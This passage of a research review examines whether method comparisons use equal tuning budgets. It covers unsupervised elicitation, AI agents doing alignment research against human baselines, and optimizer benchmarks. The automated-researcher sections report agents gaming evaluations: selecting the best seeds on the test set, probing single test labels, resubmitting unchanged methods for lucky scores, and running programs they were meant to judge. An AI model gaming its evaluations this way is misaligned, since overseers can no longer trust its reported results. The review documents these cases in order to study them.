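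The revised paper also describes a faster version of ICM for large datasets, and this version looks a lot like bootstrapping with consistency. The model labels everything zero-shot, and its most confident prediction in each group determines the labels for the rest of the group. The method then splits the examples into parts and relabels each part with a model fine-tuned on the others. It doesn't start from random labels or check whether the score has risen. If this version works as well as the original, that supports Shrivastava and colleagues' view of which components matter.

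The disagreement may be partly about names. Bootstrapping gives each example the label that the model predicts from earlier labels, so it tends to produce mutually predictable labels without computing the score. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this connection mathematically, treating simple bootstrapping as an approximation to optimizing coherence and ICM as optimizing a variant of the same objective. On this account, coherence may well be useful even if ICM's compute-intensive method of finding it is not.

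*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) is the nearest thing to a defence of ICM, and it supports that reading. Mahbub, Pei and Feng, who is also one of ICM's inventors, used ICM to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as Nigerians or Republicans. ICM's labels worked as well in prompts as the correct ones, giving 71.7% accuracy against 71.2% on questions about national opinion and 81.9% against 81.0% on American political opinion. When they randomly altered ICM's labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate, accuracy on new questions fell by about 8 points on both datasets.

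This is good evidence that incoherent labels do harm, but the study did not test bootstrapped labels, which might have done just as well as ICM's. It also had no random-label baseline. Random labels would probably have helped less here than in the earlier experiments, because the final predictions came from models already trained to follow instructions, which need less help with answer format.

The study suggests that ICM doesn't always collapse. Mahbub and colleagues ran it on six models with one set of hyperparameters, and it usually recovered most of the gain from correct labels. With the smallest model, however, predictions were worse with ICM's examples than with zero-shot prompting on three of the four datasets.

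### Datasets where truth is harder to find

Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that the usual datasets were too easy, and most of the same researchers then built harder ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) identifies three convenient properties of the standard tests: no feature is more salient to the model than truth, the training set has roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, and every claim has a definite answer. A real task that people cannot check may have none of these properties.

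They tested zero-shot prompts, random-label prompts, bootstrapped prompts and several probes. The probes included CCS and one that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the activations for "true" and "false" versions of the claims differ most. They also trained an easy-to-hard probe on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, hoping it would carry over to the harder one.

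| Missing property | Dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truth stands out most | Maths solutions, one of which a "professor" agrees with | Most methods lost over 10 points |
| Truth stands out most | Political statements, to be judged for factual accuracy | Nearly all methods tracked political leaning more closely |
| Balanced training set | Maths solutions that are all correct | CCS and PCA probes did much worse than with balanced data |
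| Balanced training set | Computer commands, 99% or 100% of them safe | Only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 |
| Definite answers | Maths solutions mixed with political value judgements | Every method was about as confident about politics as about maths, or separated the two by subject |

The professor in the table's first row picked one of two solutions at random, so his opinion carried no information, but the methods still followed it. Less noticeable features did less harm. Extra punctuation changed most scores by under 5 points, and rewriting a solution in the past or future tense changed most by under 2.

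With the political statements, the same methods could label political leaning correctly when the prompt asked for it, but they still labelled leaning when the prompt asked for factual accuracy. The only exceptions were ensembles, which combine the scores of many PCA probes. In a similar test with online comments, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, and most methods identified toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones. The exception was bootstrapping, so no method avoided labelling the more obvious feature in both tests.

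Imbalance had less consistent effects. Training only on incorrect maths solutions did not harm the CCS and PCA probes, and sometimes helped them. Imbalance in the computer commands did not affect the easy-to-hard probe because it did not train on them. That probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the commands with the larger Llama model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. A weaker AI model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe command sequences and in none of the malicious ones. This accidental clue could have inflated any method's score, which makes the low scores more striking.

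For the mixed set of maths and politics, Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths solutions:

$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

$G$ stands for the scores on maths, $P$ for those on politics, and $\mu$ for their averages. A good method gives the political claims scores close to the middle, which brings the result near 100%. All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods stayed below 60%. If the two averages are equal, the political scores were spread at least 82% as widely as the mathematical ones. Bootstrapping scored low because it was too confident on politics, though it was accurate on maths. CCS instead scored low because it mostly separated the maths from the politics.

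Canavan and colleagues gave the unsupervised probes some help by using the layer on which CCS had done best on ordinary GSM8K and by consulting the correct labels to decide which end of a probe's scale meant "true". Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the probes' failures. Combining unsupervised and easy-to-hard training improved the results only sometimes.

The study tested bootstrapped prompts instead of ICM, on the grounds that they had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute. The evidence for similar accuracy comes from the easier datasets and from ICM scores obtained with the faulty prompt, so the two methods might differ on the harder datasets. ICM has at least one of the same weaknesses, though. Wen and colleagues built a set of poems in which the "better" one always mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing, because the rule was unrelated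 to what the model had learned about good poems.

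## Methods found by AI researchers against human baselines

People may be unable to judge a stronger model's work. One answer is to train the model without labels. Another is to train it on a weaker supervisor's labels and hope that it does not copy the supervisor's mistakes. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that AI agents had found much better ways of doing this than two people had. In August, a second study had agents correct ten kinds of bad behaviour and compared their methods with ideas from 28 researchers. The agents did better in both studies, but they also had many more attempts. The two sides' tuning budgets, which here include researcher hours, were very unequal.

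### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed weak-to-strong supervision as a stand-in for people supervising models smarter than themselves. They fine-tune a small model on correct labels, and this weak teacher then labels new examples, making some mistakes. A strong model trains on the teacher's labels. Another copy of the strong model trains on correct labels, to measure how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

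$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong student reaches 80% when trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 65% when trained on the teacher's labels, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. Unequal tuning can inflate the PGR. If poor settings had limited the student to 70% with correct labels, the same 65% would give a PGR of 0.5.

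Human researchers had made uneven progress on this problem. Burns and colleagues raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, for the largest gap they tested between teacher and student, by adding a term to the loss that rewards confident predictions. On the preference data used for ChatGPT, plain training on weak labels recovered only about 10% of the gap. EleutherAI later confirmed the basic effect with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion, but most of the refinements it tried did not beat plain training, and the evidence for the confidence term was weak. A low PGR from human-designed methods on preference data is therefore not a sign that the researchers were unusually careless.

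### Two researchers and nine agents

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, both from the Qwen family. (Jiaxin Wen had also led the work on ICM.) The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods:

- training on all the weak labels
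- training only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97 within five days. They used a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees. In the example above, where the gap is 20 points, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

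If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones or combine old ones. The agents also started with the researchers' baseline code, so the week of human work contributed to the agents' result too.

People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, which would be a little under 0.7. Wen and colleagues had also learned from many development runs how to set up the agents, for example that a fixed workflow made them worse. This tuning on the agents' side was in addition to the 800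 hours of the final search.

One of the agents' simpler methods trains the strong model for two passes on the half of the examples about which the teacher is most confident, then for three passes on all the examples at half the learning rate. Its PGR was 0.68, while the researchers' closely related baseline, training on confident labels, scored no more than 0.23. The second stage may explain the gap, but the researchers may also have missed a good setting for the baseline, or the way the agents searched may have inflated their score.

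Some of the agents' methods also used more computation than the human baselines. One that reached 0.93 trains 16 models with different random seeds and combines their predictions. A fairer comparison would use a baseline that also combines 16 models.

### Searching with the test set

Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels out of the agents' working environment, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring service that returned the PGR on the test set. The researchers acknowledge that, in effect, "our test set is a validation set".

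In an extreme case, an agent trained models using the same method with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation. A seed determines the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the examples, so picking the best of many seeds inflates the score through selection bias. Some agents also inferred individual test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed.

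A limit on submissions would have been a weak defence, because Wen and colleagues found that only a very strict one, of around ten submissions over hundreds of hours, suppressed these tricks. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that relied on cheating. Even without those entries, the test was not held out, because agents that didn't cheat also used their test scores to decide what to try next.

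Burns and colleagues had been more careful about this. They too looked at correct labels while developing their methods, but they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks until the end of the project.

### Mathematics, coding and Claude Sonnet 4

The best evidence that the 0.97 was not mostly luck comes from two other tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions are correct and judging whether programs are correct. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to these tasks without changing the methods' components. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the best human-tuned baseline scored about half as much. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's ability to judge answers without training, which was much weaker on coding than on mathematics.

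These tasks were not strictly held out, because the researchers allowed new hyperparameters for each one. The new hyperparameters could have raised the scores somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a PGR of 0.94. The test covered only two methods, so it provides little evidence about how often the agents' discoveries work on other tasks.

The agents could not have used mathematics and coding for the search itself, because both had shortcuts. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Shortcuts based on patterns in the data also worked on the harder problems that Wen and colleagues had set aside as a test, so such a test would not have exposed them.

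The last transfer test was on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The technical report identifies the tested method as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the result as the failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's own summary also calls the tested method the most effective one. It is unknown how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would do on Sonnet 4.

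The method corrects the teacher's labels before training. It first measures how strongly the untrained strong model prefers response A to response B, using several prompts and both orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on examples of that kind, and combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher chooses A and is right 70% of the time, whichever response is better. If the strong model gives A only a 10% chance of being better, the combined probability is

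$$\frac{0.7\times0.1}{0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.9}\approx0.21$$

and the method now favours B. If the strong model gives A a 48% chance, the result is 0.68, so the teacher's choice stands.

Wen and colleagues think something like the second case happened with Sonnet 4. The base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they only had it answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first. The new method may therefore have been under-tuned in this test. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models used to find them. The second method's failure on coding fits this explanation, because that method also needed the strong model to have good judgement already.

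### One attempt against 150

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used more tasks and stricter controls. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods for an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

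The score resembles a PGR. On each of three to five benchmarks, it measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so one weak result lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. A method that closes 64% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third scores 16%, although the ordinary average is 43%. A method scores zero if it fails to improve any one of the benchmarks, or if it significantly damages the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

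The human baseline came from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in a web form. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model with three random seeds. The participants ran no experiments and could not revise an idea after seeing its score.

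They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The table gives the share of the gap closed, the number of agent methods plotted, and the time the agents took to surpass the best human idea.

| Failure | Human ideas | Best human idea | Agents' methods | Agents' best | Hours to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 51% | 163 | 82% | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 152 | 67% | 14.5 |
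| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 221 | 26% | 7.4 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2% | 151 | 79% | 2.8 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 0% | 162 | 41% | 3.5 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 170 | 60% | 6.7 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 44 | 96% | 0.0 |

Some of the human scores are so low because of the rules of the comparison. Without the check on general abilities, the best human ideas would have scored 68% on deception, 15% on prompt injection and 23% on power seeking. A method got zero if it failed that check or left even one benchmark unimproved, because the score was a geometric mean. An agent could see such a failure and try again, but the human researchers could not.

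For this reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also say that the agents' figure is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, given more time and stronger incentives. They later changed the paper's title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and the abstract now calls the human methods "one-shot".

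The times in the last column also suggest that the agents did not simply start with better ideas. On jailbreaks, five agents needed 14.5 hours to beat the best of seven human proposals. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method share the same core. Both train the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly, using its own honest answers as targets. They differ mainly in refinements, and the human proposal lists its settings as "starting values to tune".

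Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments compares the ideas under nearly equal tuning. They started 30 new agent runs from the 30 human ideas and another 30 without a human idea, on the same failures and models. Both groups did about equally well, and Chen and colleagues infer that agents may not need human guidance. But human ideas also did no worse as starting points once agents had tuned them, which suggests that the large gap in the table comes mostly from iteration. The agents could drop a human idea after a fair try, so the experiment doesn't isolate the quality of the human ideas.

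### Three kinds of test

Chen and colleagues separated search data from evaluation data more carefully than the April study had. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were optimizing and saw their total scores, but not the test questions. The researchers hid another benchmark for each failure from the agents. The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark for all ten failures. If training had made no difference, ten wins out of ten would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

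Some held-out benchmarks differed more than others from the benchmarks the agents had optimized for. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, the agents optimized for text-based tests, while the held-out benchmark required the model to use tools. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark consisted only of other games from a collection the agents had already optimized for.

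The third kind of test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the replies. Before the audits, Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark as validation data to choose among the leading methods. They did not use the Petri results to select anything. The chosen methods were safer than the untrained models for almost every type of failure and conversation length, and this also held for larger models.

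Optimizing several benchmarks together seems to have been essential. When a team of agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On the other two prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so the model got worse on one of them. Three larger teams each optimized a different jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods produced almost no change on average on held-out measures. Repeated scores were enough to steer the agents toward methods that worked on only one benchmark, which counts against Chen and colleagues' argument that agents cannot overfit a benchmark if they never see its questions.

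The audits also suggest that the last part of the search added little. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5 (lower is safer), a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, they scored 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, respectively. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures and leave open whether the benefit levels off. Even so, small differences between the top methods deserve little weight.

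A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

### What does not depend on the human baseline

The unequal effort does not weaken the claim that the agents' methods make these models safer, because that claim compares each model before and after training. The evidence from the held-out benchmarks and Petri would be just as good if no human had taken part. The same reasoning applies to the April study's result on mathematics, where the student performed nearly as well as it could with correct labels.

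The size of the improvement calls for more caution. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a model with a lot of room to improve. Their check on general abilities was also loose, since a method usually failed it only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All the tests are also proxies for how a model behaves in use. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the difficult part of such research is judging what a good score implies about alignment, and that human judgement on this can be systematically wrong. Making more submissions to a scoring service does not help with that judgement.

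A later experiment was closer to production conditions but dropped the independent audit. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The agent optimized the Petri score directly, whereas Anthropic's production training had to serve many other purposes, so the two figures can't be used to rank the agent against the company's alignment team.

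### Hours, attempts and money

In the April study, the gap between the two sides was much larger in hours than in estimated cost. The agents had about seven times as many hours as the two researchers. But at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the two researchers' 112 hours would have cost $16,800 before computing, close to the agents' $18,000.

In the August study, eight hours of human work on an idea cost up to $1,200. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees ($4 an hour each), plus the GPU time for some 150 training runs. Someone with a fixed budget and a good set of benchmarks could reasonably choose the agents on cost, if methods can be tested quickly and automatically. This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers.

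To rank people and agents fairly, an experimenter would have to give both the same code, the same number of training runs and the same access to scores, then compare their final methods on benchmarks that neither side had used. The people would need weeks instead of eight hours, so the experimenter would also have to decide whether to give both sides equal time or equal money. A smaller study could leave out iteration and compare the scores of each agent's first proposal and each researcher's. Chen and colleagues already have the researchers' side of that comparison, and the first methods from their agent runs could supply much of the agents' side.

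## Optimizers compared under equal tuning and equal compute

In the studies of AI researchers, the two sides' budgets were so unequal that nobody could separate better ideas from extra attempts. Research on optimizers, the rules that update a network's weights during training, is outside alignment but gives cleaner comparisons. Two optimizers can be compared without a judge model or human ratings, because both train the same network and the better one reaches a lower loss (prediction error) or reaches the same loss sooner. Several groups have therefore compared optimizers under explicitly equal budgets, and the winner often depended on which budget they made equal.

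AdamW is the usual baseline. At each step, training computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. AdamW then updates every weight $w$ separately:

$$w_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\frac{\eta\,m}{\epsilon+\sqrt{v}}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The experimenter chooses the learning rate $\eta$ and the weight decay $\lambda$, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

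Muon, a rival optimizer from 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It averages recent gradients into a matrix $M=U\Sigma V^\top$ (its singular value decomposition) and moves the weights along an approximation of $UV^\top$. This makes every direction in the update about the same size, so a few strong directions cannot dominate. The approximation takes several matrix multiplications per step. AdamW still updates the parameters for which Muon is unsuitable, such as the embeddings that represent the input tokens. Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon.

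### Speedups that shrank after tuning

Papers on new optimizers have often claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Kaiyue Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that the AdamW baselines were under-tuned. Many of the papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. On a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a claimed twofold speedup could come entirely from the baseline's learning rate.

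Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair. Lion, an optimizer that uses less memory, did best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW did best with about 0.1.

Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, in three stages. On models of up to 520 million parameters, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They then tried more combinations of model size and data, but re-tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated the best values with a fitted formula. They measured an optimizer's speedup as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount that optimizer used.

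No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, all worked on whole matrices, and their speedup over AdamW fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. On ten tests of language ability, the largest AdamW model averaged 67.15% and the largest Muon model 66.98%.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest that the decline with model size may itself be an effect of tuning. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for larger models by rules derived or tested for that optimizer. Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon was under-tuned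 and its efficiency at the largest size fell to less than 1.1 times that of AdamW.

The disagreement may partly come from weight decay. As models grew, Wen and colleagues re-tuned four of AdamW's hyperparameters but only Muon's learning rate, because the best values of Muon's other hyperparameters had seemed stable on smaller models. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon's weight decay has to fall as the network gets wider. But the two groups also used different data and batch sizes, so this explanation is uncertain. Small tuning errors matter a lot because loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated compute.

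### Equal data against equal time

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image-classification tasks. For each optimizer on each task, they tried 23 configurations and chose the one with the lowest validation loss, averaged over a short run. They then trained each chosen configuration five times, in pairs with the same starting weights and data order.

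With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. The next table compares average validation loss over the run, first with equal data and then with equal training time.

| Task | Equal data | Equal time | Muon's data per second, relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million parameters | Muon better by 3.3% | AdamW better by 7.0% | 38% |
| Language, 33.6 million parameters | Muon better by 4.5% | AdamW better by 3.4% | 47% |
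| Images, balanced classes | Muon better by 17.0% | Muon better by 19.7% | 34% |
| Images, some classes rare | Muon better by 22.4% | Muon better by 22.3% | 41% |

Muon improved the model more per example than AdamW did, but it processed fewer than half as many examples per second. Its optimizer step took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW. Muon's larger gain per example made up for its slower speed on images but not on language.

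The time ranking depends heavily on the set-up. Muon does the same amount of matrix work per update regardless of how many tokens the update covers, and Akhtar and colleagues used only 4,096 tokens per update on a single GPU. Wen and colleagues used about a hundred times as many and cite evidence that good code keeps the extra work below 10%. Akhtar and colleagues also chose every configuration by its results at equal data, so neither optimizer was tuned for speed. In a single trial on the larger language model, using three steps instead of five to approximate $UV^\top$ cut Muon's training time by 22% and raised its average loss by only 0.74%.

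### Which budget to make equal

"Equal compute" and "equal tuning" can each refer to several budgets. Making one of them equal usually leaves others unequal.

| Budget made equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Configurations tried | cost of each try, number of hyperparameters, quality of the search range |
| Tuning compute | number of tries, earlier knowledge of where good settings lie |
| Training compute | data processed, elapsed time, operations left out of the count |
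| Training data | compute and time per example |
| Elapsed time | data processed, quality of the code, fit with the hardware |

The 1.4-fold advantage that Qiu and colleagues measured is in training compute, but they counted only the operations for running the network and calculating gradients. Muon's own matrix multiplications were therefore free. That is reasonable if good code makes them negligible, but it would be badly misleading on the set-up of Akhtar and colleagues. (Comparisons of debate methods add a further budget, computation at answering time.)

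Trying the same number of configurations for each optimizer is the easiest way to equalize tuning, but it can put a method with more hyperparameters at a large disadvantage. Suppose a third of the search range is good for each hyperparameter, and a method works only if all its hyperparameters are in the good part. A random try then succeeds one time in 9 for a method with two hyperparameters and one time in 81 for a method with four. After 20 tries, the first method has a 91% chance of at least one success and the second has only a 22% chance. The second would need about 190 tries to reach 91%.

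A badly placed search range can do even more damage. On all four tasks used by Akhtar and colleagues, Muon's best learning rate for its matrices was 0.01, while AdamW's best was between 0.0003 and 0.001. A researcher who searched from 0.00001 to 0.001 for both optimizers would never find Muon's best value, however many values they tried. The search would look fair because both optimizers had the same range, but it would favor AdamW.

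Akhtar and colleagues measured how a smaller search would have affected each optimizer. With one configuration picked at random from the 23 tried for each, Muon was on average 13.7% worse than its own best and AdamW 7.5% worse. With ten, the gaps shrank to 0.67% and 0.09%. They note that these figures depend on the search ranges they chose, and that 23 tries may cover more of one optimizer's useful range than the other's.

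### The expected best score after n tries

A single comparison at 23 tries doesn't tell a reader with a budget of five which method to use. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best validation score for every possible number of tries. If $V$ is the score of one randomly chosen configuration, the best of $n$ tries is at most $v$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $P(V\le v)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

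$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\,\big(P(V\le v)^n-P(V<v)^n\big)$$

Researchers can estimate these probabilities from the scores they already have. Suppose they try ten configurations of each of two methods. Method A scores 70 five times and 72 five times. Method B is harder to tune and scores 50 eight times and 80 twice. The formula gives $72-2\times0.5^n$ for A and $80-30\times0.8^n$ for B.

| Tries | A | B | A, corrected | B, corrected |
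|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 71.0 | 56.0 |
| 3 | 71.8 | 64.6 | 71.8 | 66.0 |
| 5 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 73.3 |
| 6 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| 10 | 72.0 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 80.0 |

Method A is better for a user with three tries, and method B is better for a user with ten. A paper that reported only the result after ten tries would mislead the user with three.

The last two columns use a correction by Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. The original estimate in effect draws $n$ scores from the ten with replacement, so it can draw the same poor score several times. This makes it too low on average for any $n$ above 1. The corrected version averages the best score over all sets of $n$ different tries:

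$$\hat U_n=\sum_{j=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,v_{(j)}$$

where $v_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest of the $N$ observed scores. In the example, the correction moves the point at which B overtakes A from six tries to five. Tang and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation based on real document classifiers. With 25 observed scores, the original estimate on average ranked a simple network above an LSTM for budgets of 20 to 25 tries, although the LSTM was really better.

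Dodge and colleagues found that which of two methods did better depended on how many configurations were tried. They tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression and a convolutional network for rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 tries, and the network did after that. But each training run took 39 seconds for the network and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression, even though the network ran on a GPU and logistic regression on an ordinary processor. All 50 tries of logistic regression took as long as two tries of the network. If the methods were compared by time instead of tries, logistic regression would stay ahead for much longer.

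Few papers gave enough information for such a calculation. In a sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 10% reported the number of configurations tried and 8% the search range. Dodge and colleagues point out that an unequal comparison is still informative if the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, because more tuning of that method would not change the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both.

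### Baselines that were never meant to be strong

Researchers sometimes warn that they hardly tuned a baseline they published, but others use it as a standard anyway. This happened with The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations. Its developers trained several networks to predict how systems such as fluids evolve, with little or no tuning and at most 12 hours per run. They presented the scores as examples of what a little compute could achieve, but later papers treated them as benchmarks to beat.

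In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) re-tuned one of these networks, a neural operator called TFNO, trying tens of configurations per dataset and keeping the 12-hour limit for each run. Their network took only one earlier moment of each simulation as input, while the published baselines could take up to four. The re-tuned network still had a lower error than both published neural operators on 15 of 17 tasks. The published TFNO's error was typically about 5 times the re-tuned one's, and at least 75 times as high on a task about the mixing of fluids of different densities.

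This is strong evidence that the published scores were poor baselines, but not that TFNO is the best type of network. The Well's other networks had also received little tuning, and Pincha and colleagues did not re-tune them. The 12-hour limit also allowed between 4 and 596 passes through the data, depending on the task. Seven of the 17 selected runs were still improving when time ran out. On one dataset, extending the limit to 36 hours reduced the error by a further factor of 4.7.

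Measurements of program speed can contain a similar mistake. The two speedups from *AutoTuneBench*, 10.6 times over a naive draft and 2.03 times over a fair baseline, are for a routine that computes GELU, a function used in neural networks. The fair baseline was the version from which the search for faster code started, so that version must already have been about 5.2 times as fast as the draft. The larger figure therefore includes a gain that the search did not produce.

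Even a proper baseline has to run on the same machine as the method it is compared with. One configuration of language model serving software was 1.174 times as fast as the baseline on one machine but only 1.005 times as fast on another machine with the same hardware model.

### Tuning rules fixed in advance

AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for optimizers, sets the tuning and compute budgets before anyone enters a method. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) argue that an optimizer with unspecified hyperparameters is only a template, so its search range and tuning procedure should count as part of the method. In one of their experiments, on a standard image network, an older optimizer with Nesterov momentum had a test error of 3.8%, against 4.1% for AdamW. After a small change to the network, the older optimizer's error rose to 7.3% and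 AdamW's only to 4.2%. Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, brought the older optimizer back to 3.8%, so whether it beat AdamW on the changed network depended on whether warm-up was part of the method.

The rules they proposed work as follows:

1. The organizers fix the networks, data, hardware and time limits, and set a target error for each task. To choose the targets, they tuned four standard optimizers with 200 configurations each and retrained the best result 20 times.
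2. Each entrant submits an optimizer and one search range for all tasks. Only the batch size may be chosen separately for each task.
3. The organizers draw 20 configurations from that range, train with each, and select the one that reaches the validation target first. They repeat this five times and use the median time.
4. On a separate self-tuning track, nobody may tune the optimizer from outside, and any time it spends adjusting its own settings counts as training time.

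Entrants can still do unlimited tuning beforehand to find a good search range. But the range has to work on every task, and the organizers also test entries on slightly altered tasks to discourage ranges that suit only the published ones.

For the first competition, the organizers reduced the 20 configurations to five. Scoring the 18 entries still took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each, as Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*. Distributed Shampoo, which works on whole matrices like Muon, won among the entries with outside tuning. It trained about 28% faster on average than tuned NAdamW (AdamW with Nesterov momentum). This gain is smaller than the twofold speedups in many optimizer papers, but it was measured across eight tasks and accounts for the time the optimizer's own calculations take.

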